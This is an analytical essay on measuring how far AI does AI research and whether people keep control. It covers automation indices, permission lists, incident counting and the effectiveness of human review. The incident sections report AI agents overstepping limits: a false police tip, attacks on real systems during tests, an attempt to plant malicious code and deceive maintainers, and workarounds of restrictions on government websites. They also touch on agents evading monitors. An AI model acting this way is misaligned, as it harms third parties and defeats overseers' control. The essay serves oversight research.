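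Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

These percentages overlap. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. The 90% includes the 26%, although the wording makes them sound separate. In August, then, close to two-thirds of the work was at AL3, where people still made the decisions and joined the pieces together, and less than a tenth was at AL2 or below.

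The index is also consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code. At AL3, an AI can write nearly every line while an engineer decides what each part should do and how the parts fit together.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate the change because it is measured against a cut-off. For example, if agents learned to connect pieces of work that engineers used to connect themselves, a quarter of all tasks might move from AL3 to AL4. The share at AL4 would rise from zero to 25%, but the average task would rise by only a quarter of a level. Publishing the share of tasks at every level for each month would show whether something like this happened at Anthropic.

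A sample from Slack and other documents could also miss some of the human work, particularly the discussions where people decide what to do. Agents log nearly everything they do, but two researchers who choose an experiment over lunch may leave no record except the instruction one of them later types to an agent. Anthropic could check for this by asking a random group of employees to keep diaries for a week and comparing the diaries with the records.

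Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports that Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies share no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

The absence of AL5 work depends on how strictly the raters apply that level. Epoch allows "little or no" human involvement at AL5. In Mint's description of the index, an AI at AL5 would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a human. A routine job that an agent does alone, after a person has pointed it out, might count as AL5 by Epoch's wording but AL4 by Mint's.

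Evidence from outside the company supports the narrower claim that AI cannot yet carry out a whole research project as well as good human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch's test of whether a model can invent a new machine-learning technique. The agents had to match the gains from a recent method, devised by people and never seen by the models, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of those gains, even though the agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

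These early results concern a single method, and inventing a method is far harder than most of a research company's daily work. An agent could fail InnovationEval and still repair a crashed training run without help. The results are good evidence that AI can't yet replace the researchers, but weak evidence about how many of the 378 categories are near AL5.

### What the percentage leaves out

A company could get quite different percentages for the work it delegates to AI, depending on how it adds up different kinds of work. If each of Anthropic's 378 narrowest categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 categories. Counting the sampled tasks instead would give more weight to common jobs such as fixing bugs, and counting hours would give more weight to jobs that take longer.

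A hypothetical company shows why this matters for control. Its index is the share of working hours spent on tasks at AL4 or above.

| Work | Share of hours | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | AL4 |
| Analysing results | 25% | AL3 |
| Setting the research agenda | 10% | AL2 |
| Deciding what to deploy | 5% | AL1 |

The company's managers have used AI only to polish their memos. The company then lets AI lead its deployment decisions. An agent reviews the test results, weighs the risks and prepares the release, and a manager approves the release. The index rises only from 60% to 65%, even though this may be the most important change to human control that the company has ever made.

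The company would reach the same 65% if it made no change to deployment and let agents lead a fifth of its analysis, for example by producing the standard charts. An outsider who sees only the index cannot tell which change the company made.

Weighting each kind of work by importance would show the difference. If deployment decisions counted for 35% of the total and coding for 20%, the change would raise the index from 20% to 55%. But people who disagree about the danger of a bad deployment will choose different weights. Listing the level for each kind of work avoids that disagreement and lets readers apply their own weights.

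Another problem with using human hours as weights is that automation changes them. Suppose the invented company originally had 100 hours of human work a week, 60 of them on coding. Agents now do most of the coding, so people spend only 20 hours a week on it, while the other work still takes 40. Coding is now 20 of the 60 human hours, so the index is 33% with current hours and 60% with the original hours, even though the company has delegated the same work in both calculations. An index weighted by human hours therefore needs to use the hours from a fixed date before the automation.

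Fixed weights eventually go out of date as well. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes which work a company does. For example, if a team hands 50 of its 100 weekly experiments to AI, and then has AI run 200 cheap ones that nobody would have bothered with before, AI's share rises from 50% to 83% (250 of 300), but people still run the same 50 experiments.

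Calling the 200 extra experiments "relatively useless" is too harsh if the purpose is to measure control. Somebody may act on their results, so they add to the demand for oversight whether or not anyone would have run them by hand. The criticism applies more strongly to claims about speed. A company whose AI does 83% of the experiments is not necessarily moving six times as fast, since the extra experiments may be worth little.

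Chan and colleagues describe a related limit of such percentages. Research might be almost completely automated but still be limited by the speed of one human activity, such as providing high-level direction. If AI then took over that activity, progress could speed up dramatically, but the metrics would barely change. In the invented company, for example, setting the agenda takes up only a tenth of the hours.

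### Headcount, computing power and spending

Three of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose use payroll records, computing logs and accounts, which companies already keep, and don't require anyone to rate tasks.

*Researcher headcount (Metric 11).* A company would count its AI researchers by team and seniority, leaving out product, marketing and legal staff. A fall in headcount could indicate both more delegation to AI and less capacity for oversight.

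However, headcount can easily rise as a company hands more work to AI. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because each researcher can do more with AI's help. A company might keep hiring for years while delegating more work to AI, and cut staff only when AI no longer needs direction. Funding and changes of strategy also affect hiring.

The same metric includes how widely performance varies among researchers, which could be estimated from salaries, code contributions and computing budgets. A widening spread might mean that some people use AI tools far better than others. Code contributions are a doubtful proxy because a researcher with fifty agents will submit more code than a colleague with two, regardless of the quality of their ideas.

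Anthropic has released some data of this kind. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior staff made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires as its use of agents grew. The share fell from 27% to 9%, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), a newsletter article about the study. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked.

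The number of junior hires can rise even as their share of all hires falls. If a company hires 100 technical people, 27% of them junior, and later hires 400, 9% of them junior, its junior hires rise from 27 to 36. The number of experienced people is probably more important for oversight today. But experienced engineers start as junior ones, so a long drop in junior hiring could leave a company short of competent reviewers some years later.

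Wilmers and colleagues report that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to follow the agents' work and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise.

Dominguez also notes that, in the study, the agent spends 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person to answer. This suggests that people still set the pace of such sessions. A drop in waiting time would be hard to interpret without more detail, because people might be answering faster or agents might be asking them less often.

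*The distribution of computing power (Metric 12).* AI companies use computing power to train models, run experiments, serve customers and run finished models for their own staff. This last use, called internal inference, includes coding and research agents. If it grows faster than inference for customers, the company is probably handing more of its work to AI. For example, a company might use 10 units of computing power for internal inference and 40 for customers. If both double over a year, the company may simply have grown. If internal use doubles while customer use stays at 40, the ratio of internal to customer use rises from 0.25 to 0.5, which is better evidence of delegation.

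The comparison can still mislead, because customer demand and efficiency improvements affect it. Safety measures can also shift computing power, as OpenAI's restriction of its Astra model did.

Anthropic's September post reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D went to safety work. Within the AI R&D that AI drove, the share was about 12%. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because they omit work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power for safety classifiers. The estimates describe how the company used its computing power, but they don't measure how much work it gave to AI, which would require separate totals for internal agents, training and customers.

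*The capital share (Metric 13).* This is the part of research spending that goes on computing:

capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

As AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to computing. A company that spends $600 million on computing, $300 million on salaries and $100 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%. If it then adds a large training run for $500 million, the share rises to 73%, though it has handed no new work to AI. If the price of computing halves instead, the share drops to 43%, though the same agents are doing the same jobs.

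Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with the distribution of computing power, which would show whether the extra money went on training or on running agents. They also mention a broader version, which would measure how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain, including chip factories.

All three metrics mostly measure delegation that has already happened. Payrolls and budgets also change slowly, so a company could hand an important decision to AI in an afternoon without changing any of the three metrics. Their advantage is that they don't depend on an AI's opinion of its own contribution. If Anthropic's index kept rising while internal inference, headcount and the capital share stayed flat, that would be a good reason to recheck the ratings.

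### More automation with more control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that people can keep control even as machines do more. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy* (2020), he replaces the single scale from full human control to full automation with two separate axes, one for human control and one for computer automation. A digital camera is high on both, because it sets the focus and exposure automatically but the photographer still chooses the subject and the moment. Riding a bicycle is high on control and low on automation. An airbag has to be high on automation and low on control because no driver could react in time.

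Shneiderman also warns about automation that takes away control where people need it. His examples include the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software could repeatedly push the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

Some evidence from AI-assisted programming fits his view. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its Claude Code tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more expertise a person had in the field, the more work Claude did per instruction. If delegation simply meant giving up control, one would expect the people best able to direct the work to delegate less.

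The study counts decisions but doesn't measure how important each one was. A poor choice about how to store passwords is a decision about method, yet it could do more damage than a poor choice about what to build next.

The camera is also an unusually easy case. A photographer sees the picture at once, can tell whether it is blurred, and loses almost nothing by taking it again. An agent may make hundreds of changes to a program, with faults that nobody notices for months. People can probably combine high automation with high control where they can judge the result quickly, undo it easily and state beforehand what they want. As these conditions weaken, the trade-off between automation and control returns. It never fully disappears for a single decision, because a person who lets an AI make the final choice gives up control of that choice, however much control they have over the rest of the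 project.

Anthropic's 26% does not measure lost control, because at AL4 a person supervises and approves the work by definition. Whether that supervision works is a separate question, on which the company has published figures for its monitoring systems. A rise to 50% might even improve control if the new AL4 work were tests and charts that engineers can check in seconds, and if they used the saved time to examine the design of experiments. The same rise would be much more worrying if it came from the choice of training data, where a mistake can shape a model long before anyone sees its effects.

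To tell these cases apart, Anthropic could also publish how long people spend on the output before they approve it, and whether they can reverse it afterwards, for each category at AL4. Both would be easier to establish for code than for research decisions.

A low automation level doesn't prove that humans are in control either. In the research department described earlier, managers signed all of the objectives, two-thirds of them exactly as AI had written them. If the managers then did most of the planning and reviewing themselves, a rater could fairly put agenda-setting at AL2. The department would score low for automation in the area where AI had the most influence over what the department did.

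## What AI systems are permitted to do and whether they keep to it

An automation level describes how much of a task an AI system does, but not which actions it may take. Two agents could repair crashed training runs at AL4, one with access to a single test machine and the other to every computer in the company. An agent's scope consists of the actions, data and systems that people have authorised for it. How wide the scope is and how often the agent goes beyond it are separate quantities, and both matter for control.

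Permissions and violations should be reported separately, because a company can reduce violations by permitting more. Suppose AI agents open a restricted database 40 times in March without authorisation. In April their managers authorise access, and the agents open it another 40 times. Violations have fallen from 40 to zero, but the agents are behaving the same way and have more authority.

### Permission lists

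Chan and colleagues propose a permission list (their Metric 14) to record what agents may do. The list covers significant actions, such as changing production code (the code behind a live service), starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data. For each action, the company records whether a person must approve it first, reviews it afterwards, or does neither. The company also notes important exceptions. Companies that use agents already have to make these decisions, so most of the work is collecting them from different teams and keeping the list up to date.

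A simple count of permitted actions gives reading a manual the same weight as releasing a model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, grade an agent's authority from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with a person's approval, to changing things directly. They also grade its surroundings, from resettable simulations to social and physical settings where effects are hard to reverse. The table below applies similar ideas to two invented companies. Each weight is the damage an action could do (1 to 5) multiplied by the difficulty of undoing it (1 for easy, 2 for hard, 3 for impossible).

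| Action | Damage | Difficulty of undoing | Weight | Company A requires | Company B requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search internal documents | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing | Approval |
| Edit a private test copy of the code | 2 | 1 | 2 | Nothing | Approval |
| Run a small experiment | 2 | 1 | 2 | Nothing | Later review |
| Change production code | 4 | 2 | 8 | Later review | Approval |
| Start a large training run | 4 | 2 | 8 | Approval | Approval |
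| Send customer data to an outside service | 5 | 3 | 15 | Approval | Nothing |

Company B is more permissive than Company A when the actions are weighted, although it lets agents take only one of them with no approval or review and Company A allows three. Company B's one action has a weight of 15, while Company A's three have a combined weight of 5. Company B might not know that it has granted this permission, for example if it connected its agents to an analytics service and nobody thought of that as sending data outside the company.

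Later review deserves some credit, but how much depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. A reviewer who finds a bad change to production code the next morning can reverse it, so one might count that action at half its weight. Later review would hardly reduce the weight of 15 for customer data leaving the company, because the reviewer can't get the data back.

The weights are judgements, and the totals depend on how finely a company divides its list. If Company B replaced "customer data" with ten separate databases, its total would rise from 15 to 150 even though what its agents may do hadn't changed. Chan and colleagues ask for actions specific enough to be meaningful and general enough to compare between companies. Publishing the heaviest single action that needs no approval would also help, because splitting an entry doesn't raise the maximum weight.

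A single entry in a list of permissions can also include many others. For example, permission to run any command on a machine may cover most of the rest of the list. Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as reading confidential files and posting to a public website.

Practice can also differ from the list. Chan and colleagues mention exceptions that managers grant too easily and approvals that people give without looking. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. To find such cases, an auditor could compare the list with the agents' passwords and activity logs. For example, a list might authorise 12 systems while the agents' passwords open 30 and the logs show activity in 14. The agents could enter 18 systems without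 authority and have entered at least two.

A company may reasonably give more authority to a system that makes very few mistakes, so a wide scope isn't necessarily a sign of weak control. But a claim that a system deserves its authority needs evidence of how the system has used it.

### What counts as an incident

Metric 10 in the same paper is a count of subversion incidents, in which an AI system tries to undermine real research work, for example by sabotaging an experiment. The count includes failed attempts. For each incident, the company would record what the system attempted, when and in what task, how it was discovered, and how severe it was. The company would also assess the cause, including whether the action seemed directed at a goal or came from misunderstood instructions.

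A measure of scope needs a broader definition, because an agent can exceed its authority while trying to do its job. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions barred it from actions such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. It broke no rule on a literal reading, but few people would say it had permission to give the police invented evidence.

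Companies could keep two counts, one of actions that broke a written limit and one of actions that any sensible operator would have forbidden. The second count requires judgement, but without it a company could lower its incident rate by writing vaguer instructions.

Misused access that harms nobody is another borderline case. In late August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that Anthropic's models had exploited various setup faults in the company's test environments, none of which led to outside systems being compromised. The number of incidents is zero if only outside damage is counted, but higher if any use of unintended access is included.

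Chan and colleagues define severity as the damage an incident caused or could have caused if it had succeeded. Actual and potential damage should be recorded in separate columns, because actual damage often depends on somebody else's precautions. The Philadelphia police, for example, say that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached their crime centre. A similar tip could get through at a police department without a spam filter.

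*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article about military systems, adds a category for missing evidence. If records show that a system exceeded its authority, that is a boundary violation. If people could not contain it in time, control failed. If the records are missing or unreliable, control is unverified. Without the last category, an organisation that keeps poor logs could report zero incidents and look better than one that searches carefully for them.

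### The AI Security Institute's test

The best-documented rate of unsanctioned action by AI agents so far comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times while comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

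Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be quite different, and a Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for it. If p is the observed share, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For AISI's result this gives about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The formula assumes that the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. If the 122 runs therefore provide only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval widens to about 3.6% to 17.8%.

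The formula also assumes that every run had the same chance of an incident, but the models differed greatly. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted, 17 came from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
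| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The overall figure of 8.2% therefore depends on AISI's mix of models. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often and seen incidents in the same share of its runs, 19 of 165 runs would have had incidents, or 11.5%. The 19 actions are a poor basis for a rate because most of them belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

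AISI's test conditions were also far from ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous cyber behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave real people alone. These conditions don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since some overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents believed that the scenario was fictional.

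Zhu and Cai argue that any such result applies to a whole configured system, which includes the model, the software around it, its environment, and the person or institution that delegates authority. A bank that uses Mythos 5 with its filters on to summarise letters has changed nearly everything except the model, so it can't assume that 8.2% of its sessions will go wrong, or that almost none will. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, which is reassuring but much weaker evidence than a measured rate.

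AISI's testers must now justify internet access, which used to be the default. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. How quickly people can contain an incident is a separate measure of control. AISI's staff found this incident through general security monitoring, after the agents had acted.

### Denominators and detection

Two days after AISI noticed its incident, Anthropic disclosed three others, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. As in AISI's test, the models ran without the standard safeguards against misuse, though Anthropic says they had their usual safety training. OpenAI also disclosed in July that its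 models had reached real systems during safety testing.

Unlike AISI, Anthropic had not meant to allow internet access, and the models' instructions described a simulation without it. The testers had authorised attacks on targets they thought were imaginary, so much of the fault lies with the set-up. But the models also had evidence that the targets were real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence otherwise in its surroundings. Chan and colleagues suggest that incident records separate causes, and such a record would list both the unintended internet connection and the model's disregard of that evidence.

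Anthropic found the first three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts that it believed involved internet access. It then scanned 481 million and found a fourth, from January. According to Anthropic, the first stage of the larger scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. The incident rate looks very different depending on which of these numbers goes underneath:

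- 3 in 141,000 is one in 47,000.
- 4 in 9.2 million is one in 2.3 million.
- 4 in 481 million is one in 120 million.

The last figure is the least informative, because a transcript in which the model never had a connection can't contain this kind of incident. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model could reach outside systems. Zhu and Cai list incomplete denominators as a typical weakness of companies' own reports. Counting runs instead of incidents would also raise the numerator from four to at least seven, because one incident consisted of attacks on the same company's website in four separate runs.

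Some companies report violations per completion, meaning a single response from the model. An agent may produce hundreds or thousands of completions in one run. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises figures Anthropic published for its Claude Mythos Preview model, which circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. If every completion had a 0.01% chance of a violation, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 completions would have a 9.5% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9999^1000). That is close to AISI's 8.2%, although 0.01% is about 800 times lower. The models and tasks were different, so the true rates may still be far apart, but the percentages alone are not enough to tell.

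Better detection can raise the published count of violations even when AI agents commit fewer of them. Suppose agents commit 100 violations one year and the company detects 40% of them. The next year they commit 75, and the company detects 80% with new monitoring. The published count rises from 40 to 60, although violations have fallen by a quarter.

To correct for this, a company can have agents commit known violations in a safe copy of its systems and see how many its monitors catch. If the monitors catch 60 of 100 planted violations and 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real violations in total. This estimate is rough, because planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems could try to evade detection, which would make even the corrected count too low.

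A company should also run new detectors over its old records and date each incident by when it happened. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the January case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August. A chart by date of discovery would suggest that the problem with the models' behaviour began in August rather than at the start of the year.

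The count should also include blocked attempts. In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If only successful violations counted, a better classifier would lower the violation rate even if the models tried just as often.

### Evidence from work outside security tests

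Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 makes it harder to attribute all these cases to tests that told models to attack things. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary describes Claude models exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms they should not have, and getting around restrictions on public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

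Search Engine Journal writes that Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from finishing a task, Claude works around the restriction when it should stop. In one evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another case, while doing internal work for a company researcher, Mythos 5 obtained data that a state agency normally charges for. The incident was minor, but it occurred in regular use.

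Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal real-world impact. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. If incidents become rarer in the following months, the narrower permissions alone could explain the decline, so the incident rate will be hard to interpret without the permission list.

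Anthropic also tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools stopped every one. This is weak evidence that they would stop future violations, because Anthropic already knew about these cases when it ran the test. A fairer test would use violations that the tools' developers had never seen.

The false police tip also shows that an early count of incidents can be incomplete. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic did not tell the police about it until October. Any total published in August would have left it out, regardless of the company's duty to disclose such incidents.

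Even if a company counts every violation, it has to decide how low the violation rate must be before it releases a model. That threshold depends partly on how much testing the company can do and how widely people will use the model. As a rule of thumb, if a model completes n independent test runs without a violation, its true violation rate is probably below 3/n. So 300 clean runs support a claim that the rate is under 1%, and it takes 30,000 to support a claim that it is under one in 10,000. At that rate, there could still be up to 100 violations a day if customers gave the model a million tasks daily.

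A company could set a separate limit for each action on its permission list, because a hundred leaks of customer data would do far more harm than a hundred forms submitted twice. The strictest limits would apply to actions that nobody can undo. For some of these, running enough tests will cost too much, and it would be cheaper to require a person's approval every time.

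## Whether human review catches errors

Requiring a person to approve dangerous actions helps only if that person notices when something is wrong, and a log of approvals can't show whether they do. Researchers find out what reviewers catch by giving them work that contains known errors, or by waiting for errors to surface later and tracing them back to the review that missed them.

### Automation bias

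Many of these experiments concern automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. This bias can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person gives up a correct judgement because the machine contradicted it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits this distinction to Mosier and colleagues.

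Omission errors can be serious. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point on commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants first made an identification, then received advice and could change their answer. Members of the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets in 3.9%. But the cadets did not show a similar advantage in accepting correct advice that contradicted their first answer.

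The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. Many approval systems discourage rejection in the same way, since approving takes one click while rejecting means writing an explanation and waiting for a new version.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments, counted nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence or none. An engineer who will have to repair a broken product is more like these experts, so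 the rates of missed errors found in the laboratory may not apply to her.

Experts can still get tired. The Straits Times article cites an eight-month study at an American technology company, where a surge in productivity from generative AI came with cognitive fatigue, burnout and worse decisions.

Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can also introduce inaccuracies and biases of its own. Their evidence includes 2019 research by Green and Chen.

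*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) concludes that the results are mixed overall. For certain tasks, a person and a system together are more accurate if the person may choose only from the system's shortlist. But this restriction reduces the person's control, because they can no longer pick an answer the system left out.

### Who looks at AI-written code

Software development has some of the best data on everyday review. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before merging it into the main program. Public projects keep a record of the whole discussion.

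*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. Of these, 12,975 (39%) had a recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 59% of that group, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed the remaining 31%. (The paper gives 40% for the mixed group, which doesn't match its own counts.) People therefore had recorded reviews on about 16% of all the pull requests.

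In 28% of the human comments, people steered the agent instead of assessing its work, so some of these human reviews weren't really reviews. But a maintainer may read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, so people probably looked at more than 16% of the changes.

People who do review AI-written code seem to spend more effort on it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers are more suspicious of AI, that the code is worse, or that the agents need more explanation. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such data offer limited insight into how individual reviewers judge a change.

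Users of Anthropic's Claude Code supervise it differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Their supervision therefore looks weaker when measured by approvals but stronger when measured by interruptions. They may have stopped approving routine steps and started watching for problems instead, but we can't tell which group supervises better without knowing how many errors each one missed.

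Some companies respond to the risk by requiring a more experienced reviewer. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This could work well if the senior engineers have time to read the changes, but otherwise it mostly determines who is blamed for errors. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. Reviewers' time is already short at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

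### Measures of review

Several simple measures describe a review process, and each can look good for the wrong reason.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Outputs reviewed ÷ all outputs | A glance counts as much as a full audit. |
| Delay | Time between an output and its review | A good average can hide a few outputs that did damage before anyone saw them. |
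| Escalation rate | Cases passed to a more senior or specialised person ÷ cases reviewed | It falls when problems become rarer, and also when reviewers stop noticing them. |
| Override rate | Outputs that people reject or change ÷ outputs reviewed | It includes good outputs that people reject by mistake. |
| Time per item | Review time ÷ items reviewed | The average doesn't show which items got the attention. |
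| Surviving defects | Defective outputs found after review ÷ outputs that passed | A defect counts only once somebody finds it. |

Metric 8 in the list by Chan and colleagues would supply the time figures. Software on researchers' computers would classify on-screen activity, with separate categories for directing AI assistants, reviewing AI output and debugging it. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. Chan and colleagues note that screen time doesn't measure mental effort and leaves out thinking done away from the computer. Employees may also dislike software that monitors their screens.

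Average review time doesn't show how reviewers divided their time among outputs. If the software shows that a team spent 20 hours reviewing 1,000 outputs, the average is 72 seconds each. The reviewers might have spent 72 seconds on every output, or five seconds on each of 950 outputs and about 22 minutes on each of the other 50. The second approach is better if those 50 were the dangerous ones, and much worse if the reviewers picked them badly.

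Metric 9, oversight effectiveness retrospectives, measures more directly whether review works. A company would randomly sample AI-generated pull requests, data analyses and records of how a training run was monitored. For each one, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, how thoroughly, and how much AI helped with the review. It would also record any defects found, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, between review and production, or after the output was in use. The company would then publish the share of defective outputs and how long the defects took to find, sorted by severity.

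Comparing defect rates by level of review can be badly misleading if a company reviews its riskiest work most carefully. Suppose engineers audit 100 risky changes in detail, 25 of which are defective, and glance at 900 routine ones, 20 of which are defective. The audits catch 17 defects (68%) and the glances catch 2 (10%). That leaves defects in 8 of the audited changes (8%) and 18 of the others (2%), so auditing looks harmful if the company compares only the remaining defects. To measure the effect of auditing, the company could randomly assign changes of similar risk to an audit or a glance.

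Last week's outputs will also nearly always look cleaner than last year's, because people have had less time to find faults in them. A company can avoid this distortion by counting only defects found within a fixed period after release, such as 90 days.

Chan and colleagues expect Metric 9 to take more work than any of the other oversight measures they recommend to companies. Many outputs are written partly by humans and partly by AI, so somebody has to track which parts the AI wrote. People also disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones.

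A limited version is possible with public code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them. Merged pull requests from agents contained such changes less often than those from people in every quarter of development, but the difference was statistically significant only in the fourth. This is mildly reassuring about agents' code, but it provides little evidence about review, because the comparison doesn't separate code that people checked carefully from code they merged unread, and agents may have received easier tasks.

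### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect and seems to show that people are willing to disagree with the AI, but reviewers with the same rate can catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose a company gives two reviewers the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are defective. Each rejects 50, an override rate of 5%. One catches 40 of the defects and wrongly rejects 10 sound outputs. The other rejects outputs at random. On average, she catches 2.5 defects and wrongly rejects 47.5 sound outputs, so the outputs she approves contain the same share of defects as the original 1,000.

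Signal detection theory, which scientists use to study how well people or instruments pick out a signal from noise, can tell the reviewers apart. It starts with two proportions:

hit rate H = defective outputs rejected ÷ all defective outputs

false-alarm rate F = sound outputs rejected ÷ all sound outputs

The careful reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. The random reviewer has 5% for both.

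The theory imagines that every output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Sound and defective outputs form two overlapping bell curves along this scale, and the reviewer rejects everything beyond some threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. Her criterion, c, describes where she puts the threshold. If the two curves are equally wide, then

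d′ = z(H) − z(F)

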